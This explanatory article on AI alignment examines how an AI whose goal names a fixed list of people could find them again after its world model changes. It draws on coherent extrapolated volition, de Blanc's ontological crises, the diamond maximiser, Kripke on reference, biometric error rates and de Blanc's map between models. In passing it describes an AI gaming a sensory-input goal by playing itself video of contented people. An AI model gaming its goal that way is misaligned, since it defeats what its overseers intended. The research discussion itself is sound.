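# Re-identifying a fixed list of people after an AI's world model changes

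## A list of people and a world model that changes

Re-identifying a fixed list of people is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It arises when an AI's goal refers to particular individuals and the AI later replaces its way of describing the world. Suppose an AI has the task of acting on the wishes of certain named people. At first, its internal description of the world includes people as objects, so the names refer to objects in that description. Later the AI finds that it predicts events better with a description in terms of cells, particles or patterns of information, in which nothing is labeled with anyone's name. The people haven't changed, but the AI needs a way to find them again in the new description, and if it makes a mistake it will act on the wishes of the wrong people.

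### Whose wishes

The best-known proposal with this structure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He uses "volition" to mean what someone wants, even if they mistakenly choose something else. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B. Extrapolating a volition means using a model of someone's mind to work out what they would choose after learning and thinking more. The extrapolated volitions are coherent where many people's wishes agree, and the AI would act only on those wishes.

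Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind, possibly starting from a complete readout of the brain. Such an AI has to know which brain is Fred's before it can extrapolate anything on Fred's behalf.

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes go into the calculation. Yudkowsky included every human then alive and left it to their joint volition to decide whether to add chimpanzees in a later round. The fullest defence of that choice is in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment. Part of the defence is that if people ought to care about mammals, and would conclude as much after enough thought, their extrapolated volitions will protect mammals anyway. If the programmers add mammals to the base and turn out to be wrong, the mistake may be permanent, and extrapolated animals might have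 preferences that everyone would regret including.

By itself, that argument would also justify a base containing only the people who built the AI, since they could always decide later to care about everyone else. So the article adds a political argument. Unlike other mammals, living people can object, withdraw support or fight over who gets to rule. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. The article excludes the dead because they cannot object either, although their wishes would be less alien than those of any other excluded group. The living can still vote to include a dead person, such as the physicist Leo Szilard.

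Infants, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients who might one day be revived cannot complain either, yet Arbital includes them in the base. It does so because ignoring powerless living people seems more callous than ignoring the dead, because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, because their relatives might take offence, and because including them keeps the boundary simple. A commenter on the article doubts that the boundary is so obvious. One person might weight everyone alive equally, another might weight people by their present influence, and another might count all humans who ever lived, and the commenter sees no strong Schelling point among these. That dispute is about fairness and remains open. For the problem of finding people again, the important point is that "everyone alive" implicitly refers to a particular date. Once someone fixes that date, the base is a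 finite set of individuals that someone could in principle write down.

### A list or a property

An AI can be given its extrapolation base either as a property, such as "every living human", which it tests against whatever it finds in its world model, or as a list of individuals, with no test.

A property such as "person" becomes hard to define when the AI starts to describe people in terms of their parts. An Arbital article on this problem, hosted on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses chimpanzees as an example. While "person" is a basic category, nobody has to specify its boundaries. Suppose someone redefines it in terms of brain regions and abilities, such as a frontal cortex of a certain size, planning, empathy and recursive language. Chimpanzees have some of these and lack others, so any new definition either includes or excludes them, and whoever writes it settles a moral question,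 perhaps without noticing.

With a fixed list, the AI never needs a definition of "human" in any vocabulary. The people who compile the list settle the hard cases one by one on the day they fix it, which is the anchor date. Nothing the AI later concludes about what counts as human can add or remove a member. This makes the list rigid (a child born the next morning is not on it), and it requires a great deal of matching, because the AI has to find every entry again after each change in its description of the world. A badly translated property can drop a whole class of people at once, while with a list the AI tends to lose people one at a time unless the matching method has a systematic bias.

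A fixed list still leaves borderline cases to settle for individual entries. If someone on the list suffers severe brain damage, the AI must decide whether that entry still refers to anyone. Yudkowsky raised a related worry about an AI that grants each individual their own wish. He asked how its programmers would define an individual, and objected that they would have to get the rules for individuals' interactions right "until the end of time, on the very first try". He proposed letting humanity's joint volition revise the starting rules, including the base of people whose volition counts. A list can serve as such a starting point, but the first round of revision still has to consult the right people.

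Yudkowsky also mentioned extrapolating from an idealised generic human as a fallback, in case the volition of actual humanity turned out to be unacceptable. That would remove the matching problem, but the AI would be acting on the wishes of someone who does not exist.

### When the AI's description of the world changes

A world model is an AI's internal description of the world, from which it predicts what it will observe. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a narrower definition: any approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They proved that an agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, whatever its design. The proof offers the agent either-or goals and reads the probabilities off its choices. Let $P$ be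 a true probability and $\hat{P}$ the value recovered from the agent. Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can chain together, and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an agent that handles chains of 51 sub-goals has a model accurate to about 0.105, and one that handles 501 has a model accurate to about 0.033. An AI competent enough for anything like CEV should therefore contain a model in which to look for people. But the theorem covers only predictions and does not guarantee that the model contains one object per person. Its proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, which is far from the situation of an AI among billions of people.

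A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things it contains, such as people, cells or particles. An ontology shift happens when an AI replaces one ontology with another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described how the AI's goal can then refer to states or objects of the old ontology and have no clear meaning in the new one. An agent in that state is in an ontological crisis. The LessWrong entry on the term gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

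The usual example for machines, which the Arbital article on LessWrong works through, is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks exact, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, every atom is a basic token, carbon tokens have type 6, and each token comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then a short piece of code that counts the type-6 tokens bonded to exactly four others of type 6. When the AI learns that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, its better model no longer contains type-6 tokens. The code then counts zero in every possible future, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

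A human can easily see that the carbon atoms in the old model were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this repair utility rebinding, after the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for the AI, but offers no general formula for it. De Blanc had tried mapping the states of the new model back to those of the old, an approach he called ad hoc. Even a successful repair leaves choices to make. Carbon-14 has two extra neutrons and forms the same bonds, and the old code doesn't specify whether it counts, which is the same problem that chimpanzees raised.

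Forbidding the AI to change its ontology does not help. The article describes an AI that can consider only hypotheses about universes of basic atoms. When it sees quantum experiments, it concludes that an enormous computer made of atoms must be simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera, so it tries to make diamonds in the world outside that computer. An AI that had to treat people as basic objects forever could go wrong in a similar way, by deciding that the real people on its list were somewhere other than in their bodies. De Blanc makes the more practical objection that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. He also considered defining the goal by the AI's own sensory input, which stays the same when the ontology changes, but rejected this because the input is only a proxy for events outside. An AI whose goal was to see video of contented people from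 the list could just play itself the video.

Arbital's article argues that ontology shifts are likely to come well before any revolution in physics. A realistic AI cannot track every atom, so it models the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It can change how it represents diamond as soon as it finds a representation that takes less computation, long before it discovers anything new about what diamond is. Similarly, an AI might begin with one object per person and then find that it predicts a town better with a model of households, or illness better with a model of organs. Such changes could happen more than once during ordinary learning, without any announcement.

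One safeguard is for the AI to ask its programmers whenever it cannot tell what its goal refers to. But after its world model changes, the AI may first have to re-identify the programmers. The article gives the example of an AI whose instructions described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose new world model contains only quantum fields. Any design with this safeguard therefore has to solve the list problem for at least a few people.

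### Two questions about each person

The essay *Pointing to a Flower* poses the task in a simpler setting. A simulation models a garden molecule by molecule, and a piece of code must pick out one particular flower. The code should be able to list the particles inside that flower at any moment. It should also keep tracking the same flower while the flower moves, blooms, wilts and replaces most of its molecules, and while similar flowers grow nearby.

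For a person, these demands become two questions. Which part of the new model is this person now, and which later thing is the same person? An AI that answers only one of them correctly can still fail. An exact inventory of the particles in someone's body at noon today identifies that person at noon, but it goes out of date as the body replaces its cells. A perfect rule for following people through time doesn't help an AI that started with the wrong body. If someone made a copy of a person, the second question might have two answers.

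In practice the AI often faces both at once, because its world model changes some time after the anchor date. Suppose the list is dated 1 July 2026 and the model changes in 2031. The AI could follow each person through the old model up to 2031 and then look for them in the new one, which works only if the old model tracked them well for those five years. Or it could use the new model to reconstruct July 2026, find each person on that date and follow them forward. That reconstruction depends on what people recorded at the time.

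### Ana, Ben and Carl

A list of three people, Ana, Ben and Carl, is enough to show most of the difficulties. Ana's genome differs from everyone else's, so a record of it would identify her in any model detailed enough to represent DNA. Ben and Carl are identical twins, so they have the same parents, the same birthday and nearly the same DNA, but their memories and their locations on the anchor date distinguish them.

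The harm a mistake does depends on its form. When the three people have equal weight, swapping Ben's and Carl's entries leaves the combined result unchanged, because both men's wishes still count equally. If both entries lead to Ben, his wishes get two thirds of the total weight and Carl's get none. Even a swap does harm once entries hold anything personal, such as a refusal that Carl put on record.

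A list of everyone alive would have about 8.3 billion entries. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8,300,678,395 for 1 July 2026, while the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month. These projections differ by roughly a hundred million people, so the compilers could not use a headcount to tell whether they had finished. Losing one entry would barely affect the total, and Yudkowsky thought that very rough modelling of individuals might be enough to predict some of what humanity wants. Losing every infant, or everyone without documents, would be more serious.

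Singling out one person among everyone alive takes only about 33 bits of information. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, and 33 halvings are enough for $2^{33} = 8{,}589{,}934{,}592$ people, more than are now alive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains that a fact true of a fraction $p$ of people supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits. A birthday supplies 8.51 bits. Living in ZIP code 40203, which had 452 residents in 2007 when the world held 6.625 billion people, supplies 23.81. Gender adds 1, for a total of 33.32, more than the 32.6 bits needed to identify one person that year. The 2026 requirement is 32.95 bits, so 33 still suffice, but at the current population growth rate of 0.83% a year they will fall short in about four years. The number of possible wrong matches therefore keeps growing after the list's anchor date,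 even though the list itself is fixed.

The 33 bits must come from independent facts. As EFF points out, a star sign adds no information if the birthday is already known. The facts must also distinguish the person from everyone else. Ben's genome, parents and date of birth together hold far more than 33 bits, but nearly all of that information is equally true of his twin, Carl, so the one bit that separates them is still missing. The facts must still be usable after the world model changes, too. A ZIP code narrows the search to a few hundred people in a model that contains towns and postal services, but it can't be used in a model of particles until someone works out which region of space it covers.

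Before the AI's ontology changes, whoever draws up the list has to choose what to record about Ana, Ben and Carl, since nobody can return to the anchor date for a better scan. After the change, the AI can translate the old model's "Ana" into the new terms, or search the new model directly for something that fits her record. It then has to settle which cells or particles are hers at that moment and follow her as her body replaces them, with some rule for cases in which a copy or an interruption makes it unclear who continues her life. The last steps are to check the matches and decide what the AI should do about a person it cannot confidently find.

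## Choosing what to record about each person

Suppose the compilers of the list choose 1 July 2026 as the anchor date and need to record something to identify Ana. They could write down her name or a description of her, store a pointer to the object that represents her in the AI's current world model, keep a physical record such as a photograph or a genome, or note exactly where she was at noon that day. Any of these would be enough to find her on 2 July, but after an ontology shift some would work much better than others, because each depends on a different part of the old world model.

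### Descriptions

A description looks safe, since anyone can read it and check it. The compilers would write down twenty facts about Ana, and the AI would later look for whoever fits them. Philosophers once explained ordinary names in much the same way. On the description theory of names, which Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, traced to Frege and Russell and then attacked, a name refers to someone by way of properties that the speaker associates with that person. In the version with weights, the name refers to the one individual $y$ who has most of the properties by weight:

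$$\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(y) > \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i$$

Here $\varphi_i(y)$ is 1 if $y$ has the $i$-th property and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that property's weight. If nobody passes, or several people do, the name refers to nothing.

Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, everyone who says "Gödel" would then be talking about Schmidt, and they plainly aren't. Suppose Ana's entry describes her as the founder of a clinic, but her business partner founded it and Ana got the credit. The compilers meant Ana, but the AI would act on her partner's wishes.

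A description can also fit nobody. Kripke points out that biblical scholars think Jonah existed without thinking that a big fish swallowed anyone. A few wrong dates and an old address could mean that Ana's entry fits nobody either. Descriptions can also be circular. If the compilers describe Ben only as Carl's twin brother and Carl only as Ben's, the two entries fit every pair of twin brothers. Kripke raises the same objection to identifying Cicero as the man who denounced Catiline and Catiline as the man Cicero denounced.

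Defenders of the theory have replies, some of which Holton (2005) lists. One is to choose the description more carefully, such as "the person widely believed to have taught Alexander" for Aristotle. Kripke answers that if everyone uses "Gödel" for the man to whom people attribute the theorem, nobody has yet attributed it to anyone. He does accept Robert Nozick's point that any correct theory of reference that doesn't itself rely on the notion of reference yields a trivially correct description, "whoever satisfies the theory". For a list, that suggests a more useful kind of description, such as "the person whose eye this camera photographed at 9:14 on 1 July 2026". This description relies on a causal connection to Ana rather than on her reputation, so it isn't true of her business partner.

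After an ontology shift, the AI would also have to translate every property before it could look for Ana, because "founder" and "clinic" belong to the old ontology as much as "person" does.

### Names

Kripke's own account starts with what he calls a baptism. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people hear it from the friends. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes the first step as introducing a label for something, which its first users then pass on. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as whoever they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is using it as a new name. If the chain is intact, a speaker who knows only that Feynman is some sort of physicist can still use the name to refer to him.

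When the compilers write "Ana", they refer to her even if much of what they believe about her is false. But the name alone is not enough for the AI to find her, because the letters don't describe her. They are connected to her through a history involving her parents, a registry clerk and whoever typed the list. With a model of particles, the AI would have to find those people, and the sounds and marks with which they passed the name on, before it could find Ana. If it has only their names too, it can't start the search. At least some entries must therefore identify people by something other than a name.

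It is also unclear which histories of use determine who a name refers to. The name "Santa Claus" may lead back to a real saint, but Kripke doubts that children who use it are referring to him. He says he is offering a better picture of reference, not a full set of conditions. That is reasonable in philosophy, but an AI that follows chains of use would need the missing conditions.

People can also share a name. Kripke is sympathetic to counting "Aristotle" the philosopher and "Aristotle" Onassis as two distinct names that sound alike. A list can make the same distinction by giving each person a number, as India's national identity system, Aadhaar, does with 12 digits. But a number can be traced to a person only through the register that assigned it.

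### Tokens in the old model

The most convenient entry is a pointer to the AI's existing representation of Ana, say object 4,417 in its world model. On the anchor date, this may be richer than any file the compilers could assemble, since it connects to everything the AI has learned about her. But an ontology shift also destroys it most completely, because object 4,417, like the diamond maximiser's carbon tokens, exists only in the model that the AI has replaced. If the AI keeps a frozen copy of that model, it can try to translate the token, but no translation can add a distinction that the old model lacked. For example, if the AI never needed to tell Ben from Carl, it may have used one object for both of them.

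### Records and dated places

A record of an observation best survives a change of world model because it doesn't depend on the ontology. A digital photograph of Ana is a grid of numbers that a particular camera produced at a particular time. The old model, which contained people, had to make those numbers reasonably likely, and the new one must too. If the new model couldn't account for the archive of photographs, the AI would have had a reason to keep the old one. A good new model therefore contains some explanation of why the camera produced these numbers, and Ana is part of that explanation whatever concepts the model uses.

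A photograph also depends on the camera and the lighting. To help separate these from the person, the compilers could use the same camera to photograph an empty chair, then Ana in the chair, then Ben, so that the AI can look for what changed between the pictures. A cruder model might also predict photographs fairly well from general facts about faces, with no part that corresponds to Ana. A record can help the AI find a person only if the new model represents that person in enough detail, and locating data inside a physics model is also a hard problem. De Blanc's objection to goals defined by sensory input is weaker here, because the AI would use the photograph as a clue to who Ana is and would gain nothing by producing more like it.

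The compilers should keep raw data about each person. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Aadhaar that turns a resident's ten fingerprints, two irises and face into a template of 3,456 numbers. Neural networks compute the templates, so a system built on different networks can't use them. Anyone who replaces the system must compute new templates from the original enrolment data of more than a billion people. An AI that had kept only templates from its old model would have no data from which to compute new ones.

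A record can identify a person by where they were at a particular time, but the AI should use that description only once, to find the person in the actual world, and then reason about that person. Suppose that at noon on 1 July Ben is in a certain hospital bed and Carl is in another city. An AI that extrapolates volitions has to consider what Ben would want if he had learned more, and in some of those imagined histories Ben is well and Carl is in the bed. If the AI reads Ben's entry as "whoever is in that bed at noon", it will start extrapolating Carl's volition instead of Ben's. Kripke makes the same distinction when he argues that naming a star by its coordinates only fixes what the name refers to, and that the description doesn't become the name's meaning. He calls an expression that picks out the same individual in every possible situation a rigid designator. "Nixon" is one, and "the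 US president in 1970" isn't, because Humphrey might have won.

Kripke thought that finding people in imagined situations was mostly a false problem, since possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". We simply say that we are imagining a history in which Nixon lost. Once the AI has found Ben, it can stipulate that an imagined history is about him, but it can't stipulate which particles are Ben. An AI with a new ontology is in roughly the position of the observer in the picture Kripke rejects, who sees through a telescope that someone has red hair but never that he is Nixon.

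To use a dated place, the AI needs a model that includes space and time, or at least recovers them approximately. Any model that predicts the readings of clocks and satellite-navigation receivers probably does. The AI also needs evidence about who was there, so coordinates alone are much weaker than coordinates with the device readings that produced them.

| Entry | What the AI needs after the shift | Ana | Ben and Carl |
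|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The people who passed the name on | Works if the AI can recover the chain | Works if nobody on the chain mixed up the brothers |
| Description | Every property in new terms | May fit someone else, or nobody | Parents, birthday and upbringing fit both |
| Token in the old model | A translation of the old model | Depends on the translation | Fails if one object stood for both |
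| Genome | An explanation of the sequencing data | Singles her out | Fits both |
| Dated place | Space, time and evidence of who was there | Finds her at that moment | Separates them |

If one person in a thousand has a living identical twin, a genome leaves 8.3 million entries ambiguous on a list of 8.3 billion. Fingerprints differ even between identical twins, so a scan of Ben's fingers would help, but Koner and colleagues give no separate error rate for twins. Their system adds up weighted scores, much as the description theory does, and gives the face more weight than any other single trait. That weighting works for the population as a whole but is wrong for Ben and Carl.

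Recording where each person was at a given time also has hard cases. A baby in its mother's arms is within a metre of her, so an imprecise location could match both, though their genomes differ. Conjoined twins share both a genome and a location, so their entries would have to specify which brain is whose.

### What an error rate means for 8.3 billion entries

Governments already collect fingerprints, irises and faces in bulk, and the error rates of those systems give some idea of how accurate a list of everyone could be. A search can miss someone who is in the database or return a match for someone who isn't. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that adjusting a system to make one of these errors rarer makes the other more common, so a missed-match rate means little without the false-match rate. The threshold for accepting a match is chosen at the checking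 stage.

*Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, by the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, gives the system's error rates at the end of 2011. Koner and colleagues, several of whom work at the authority, tested their newer system on a larger sample, searching only for adults. The NIST figures, from May 2026, are for one developer's algorithm in a continuing test of iris recognition. It wasn't the most accurate entry; Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation* reports a different leader. The last column multiplies each missed-match rate by 8.3 billion.

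| System | Database | False matches | Missed matches | Missed out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIDAI, fingers and irises | 84 million | 0.057% | 0.035% | 2.9 million |
| Koner and colleagues, fingers, irises and face | 220 million | 0.5% | 0.3% | 25 million |
| NIST, two irises | 500,000 | 1% | 0.51% | 42 million |
| NIST, two irises | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.61% | 51 million |
| NIST, one iris | 500,000 | 0.1% | 11.3% | 938 million |

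UIDAI published the best figures in the table partly to answer critics in the press and parliament, so those figures deserve more caution than results from an independent test.

The last column is too optimistic, because a larger database offers more chances for a wrong match. In Koner and colleagues' tests at a fixed false-match rate of 0.1%, the missed-match rate rose from 0.15% with one million people to 4% with 220 million, and a database of everyone alive would be about 38 times larger than that. The exact values are uncertain, since the paper gives missed-match rates between 0.01% and 0.28% in different places for 20 million people at the same false-match rate, but the rate clearly rises with database size. With ten fingerprints and a setting that wrongly matches one in a billion pairs of strangers, their system recognises the same person 96.25% of the time, but a search through 8.3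 billion people would still return about eight strangers.

A false match does the most harm when the right person is no longer there to find. If 1% of the 8.3 billion people on the list have died by the time the AI looks for them among the living, 83 million entries have no correct match. At a false-match rate of 0.5%, the AI would match 415,000 of those entries to other people, whose wishes would then count twice.

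Many of these errors come from poor captures, such as the worn fingerprints of manual labourers or eyes with cataracts. A shortage of information isn't the cause, since a template of 3,456 numbers takes up about 110,000 bits and 33 are enough to single out one person. Using several traits helps, because a person with damaged fingers may have good eyes. In a trial in rural India, UIDAI found that fingerprints and irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone. An AI able to model whole bodies might do much better than any system in the table, because it could compare far more than fingers and eyes, though only if someone recorded those other traits at the time.

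Some people would also try to get onto the list twice. UIDAI estimated that about 0.5% of its enrolments were duplicate submissions, and Koner and colleagues describe people presenting toe prints, artificial eyes and printed photographs. At that rate, 8.3 billion enrolments would include 41.5 million duplicates, and missing 0.035% of them would leave about 14,500 people with two entries. People would also have more reason to try, because a second share in deciding what a powerful AI does is worth more than a second welfare payment.

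### People whom no register covers

If the compilers relied on identity documents, they would miss 83 million people for every 1% of humanity without any. Aadhaar's designers faced the same problem and chose biometrics instead. UIDAI considered India's birth certificates too unreliable and argued that name, address, age and gender can't tell 1.2 billion people apart. Aadhaar enrols any resident who applies, including people with missing or damaged fingers or eyes. About 0.14% of people had no usable biometrics, and staff had to check them by hand. At that rate, 11.6 million people worldwide would need manual checks, four times as many as the biometric search would miss at UIDAI's rate.

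Nobody could scan the whole world in one day. At its peak Aadhaar enrolled about a million people a day, and at that rate enrolling 8.3 billion people would take almost 23 years. The compilers would have to gather records over a long period around the anchor date, and leave out anyone who died before it or was born after it. Aadhaar keeps dead people's records because deaths in India are hard to verify, and according to Koner and colleagues it holds 1.55 billion records in a country of 1.47 billion people. So each entry needs some evidence that the person was alive on the anchor date.

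Infants are harder to re-identify than adults because the traits these systems measure are still growing. The face matching that Koner and colleagues tested gets worse for people under 15 when the two photographs are more than five years apart, and the live system handles only ages above five. UIDAI's trial found that children between 4 and 15 were as easy to match as adults, but it rescanned people after only three weeks, too soon for growth to matter. A genome is more useful for infants because it stays almost the same from birth. For a newborn, a cheek swab, the mother's identity and a dated record of where the baby was would work better than any photograph.

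Arbital's extrapolation base also includes uncontacted tribes, and taking swabs from them would end their isolation. The compilers could at most record a dated region, such as everyone living in a certain stretch of forest on 1 July 2026. To identify the individuals covered by that entry, the AI has to decide which things in the forest were people, so it needs the definition of "person" that a fixed list was supposed to make unnecessary. It would be better for the AI to do this early, using satellite images and whatever else is available, while its world model still contains people. Cryonics patients pose the opposite problem, because they are well documented and easy to locate, but it is doubtful whether anyone is still there to consult.

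### A robust entry

A robust entry would combine records that fail for different reasons. Ben's might hold:

- raw images of his fingers, irises and face, and his genome, with a specification of each device and its readings when he wasn't there;
- his position at several times around the anchor date, with the readings that established it, since one moment could catch him standing next to Carl;
- a warning that Carl is his identical twin, and a list of the records that tell them apart;
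- a pointer to his object in the old world model, and a frozen copy of that model;
- his name and any identity number, with a note of who supplied them and when;
- an instruction that all of this serves to find Ben on the anchor date and that none of it defines him.

Some people will refuse to hand over their genome and a record of their movements, so the compilers will have to accept less detailed entries for them. Storage is a smaller obstacle. At two bits for each of its roughly 3.1 billion letters, a genome takes up nearly 0.8 gigabytes, and genomes for everyone alive would take up about 6.4 exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The genome is probably the largest part of Ben's file and the least useful for telling him from Carl.

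## Translating the old model into the new one

Ben's entry holds a pointer to the object that represented him in the old world model, and the AI has kept a frozen copy of that model. After an ontology shift, the most direct way to use the pointer is to find the part of the new model that corresponds to Ben's old object. This section starts with the option of forbidding ontology changes, which would make that step unnecessary.

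### Keeping one ontology forever

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input and relies most on the simplest ones that have predicted well. Nobody could tell AIXI which part of its model is Ana, because a program that predicts its camera input perfectly might represent the world in any format, and there is no general rule for finding a person inside an arbitrary program.

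Arbital's AIXI-atomic is an agent designed to remove this difficulty by considering only universes made of basic atoms. Since every hypothesis has the same format, the programmers can write a goal that counts carbon atoms in any of them. They also supply a fixed rule that turns the light reaching the simulated camera into predicted camera data. But quantum experiments lead the agent to believe in a giant atomic computer that simulates quantum physics. It then behaves exactly as if it accepted quantum physics but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. In both cases, it would ignore almost every universe that might be real and act for the sake of the tiny fraction that contain such atoms.

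An AI that had to treat people as basic objects would have the same problem with something as ordinary as a brain injury. If Ana's character changed after one, the AI couldn't explain the change by damage to her frontal cortex, because people in its model have no parts. It might conclude that a simulated brain controls the body in the hospital and that the real Ana is somewhere else, and try to serve that Ana instead.

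A commenter on LessWrong concluded more generally that an agent never abandons an ontology if its probabilities and its goal are both written in it. The agent either becomes more and more confused or builds ever more elaborate explanations in the old terms, and its goal still applies unchanged. Such an agent has no ontological crisis, and no internal signal when its goal stops matching what the programmers meant. A translation method is therefore useful only for agents that replace their models. That probably includes any AI that resembles today's systems, since developers regularly replace one trained network with another.

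### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc worked out a translation method for finite state models, which are small enough to write down completely. Such a model has a fixed number $n$ of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a symbol (an action), the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a symbol (an observation) that depends only on that state. For each action $x$, an $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution.

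The agent replaces its old model $O_0$ with a new one, $O_1$, but its goal is a function $U$ that gives a value to each state of $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it back and applying the old goal, which gives the new goal $U \circ \phi$. He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

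To turn this into a calculation, he adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a true inverse. He then uses bisimulation, an idea from computer science, which means that each model can simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply $T_0^x$ and translate the result back. The matrix $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should therefore be close to $T_1^x$, and $\phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The two models should also predict similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

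De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p \| q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives lower probability to things that are likely under $p$. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps is the one with the lowest total:

$$S = \sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

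The formula in his paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version above follows his verbal description instead.

His example is a corridor. The agent believes it has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that there are five cells. Every entry in his matrices for the two corridors is 0 or 1, so a table can hold the same information. For each cell, it gives the place of the 1 in that cell's column of $T^R$ (the matrix for the action "right") and of $A$:

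| Cell | Old model: "right" leads to | Old model: agent sees | New model: "right" leads to | New model: agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | left end | cell 2 | left end |
| 2 | cell 3 | neither end | cell 3 | neither end |
| 3 | cell 4 | neither end | cell 4 | neither end |
| 4 | cell 4 | right end | cell 5 | neither end |
| 5 | no such cell | no such cell | cell 5 | right end |

An agent at the right end that tries to move further right stays where it is. The matrices for "left" are the mirror images.

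De Blanc used hill climbing, a search that starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The search stopped at several different local optima. In the best result from ten runs, $\phi$ translates the new cells into old ones with these probabilities:

| From | To old cell 1 | To old cell 2 | To old cell 3 | To old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
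| New cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$ translates the old cells into new ones:

| From | To new cell 1 | To new cell 2 | To new cell 3 | To new cell 4 | To new cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
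| Old cell 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the extra cell in the middle counts as half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old goal had value 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new goal has value 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but old cells 2 and 3 return to themselves with probability of about 0.85, and the new middle cell with probability of only 0.276. This hardly matters for a corridor, but it would be a failure if a person on the list had only a 28% chance of being mapped back to themselves.

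The agent may not always have to search for $\phi$. One reader of de Blanc's paper argued that the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests the map as well. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for converting old velocities into new ones. An AI that learns about cells by examining Ana's blood likewise has a link between Ana and some cells. But if developers replace the AI's entire network at once, it has no such link and has to find one by comparing the two models.

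### States are not people

De Blanc's map relates whole states of the world, while a list entry refers to one part of a state. Suppose the old model records whether Ben is well or ill and whether Carl is, which makes four states, and the new model records the same about two bodies. If $\phi$ maps "body 1 ill, body 2 well" to "Ben ill, Carl well", and treats the other states consistently, the AI can infer that body 1 is Ben. But the method doesn't require the map to pair people with bodies, and de Blanc lists larger, structured ontologies among the problems he leaves open. The full map also could not be written out. If each of 8.3 billion people can be well or ill, the model has $2^{8.3\text{ billion}}$ states, and $\phi$ needs a column for each.

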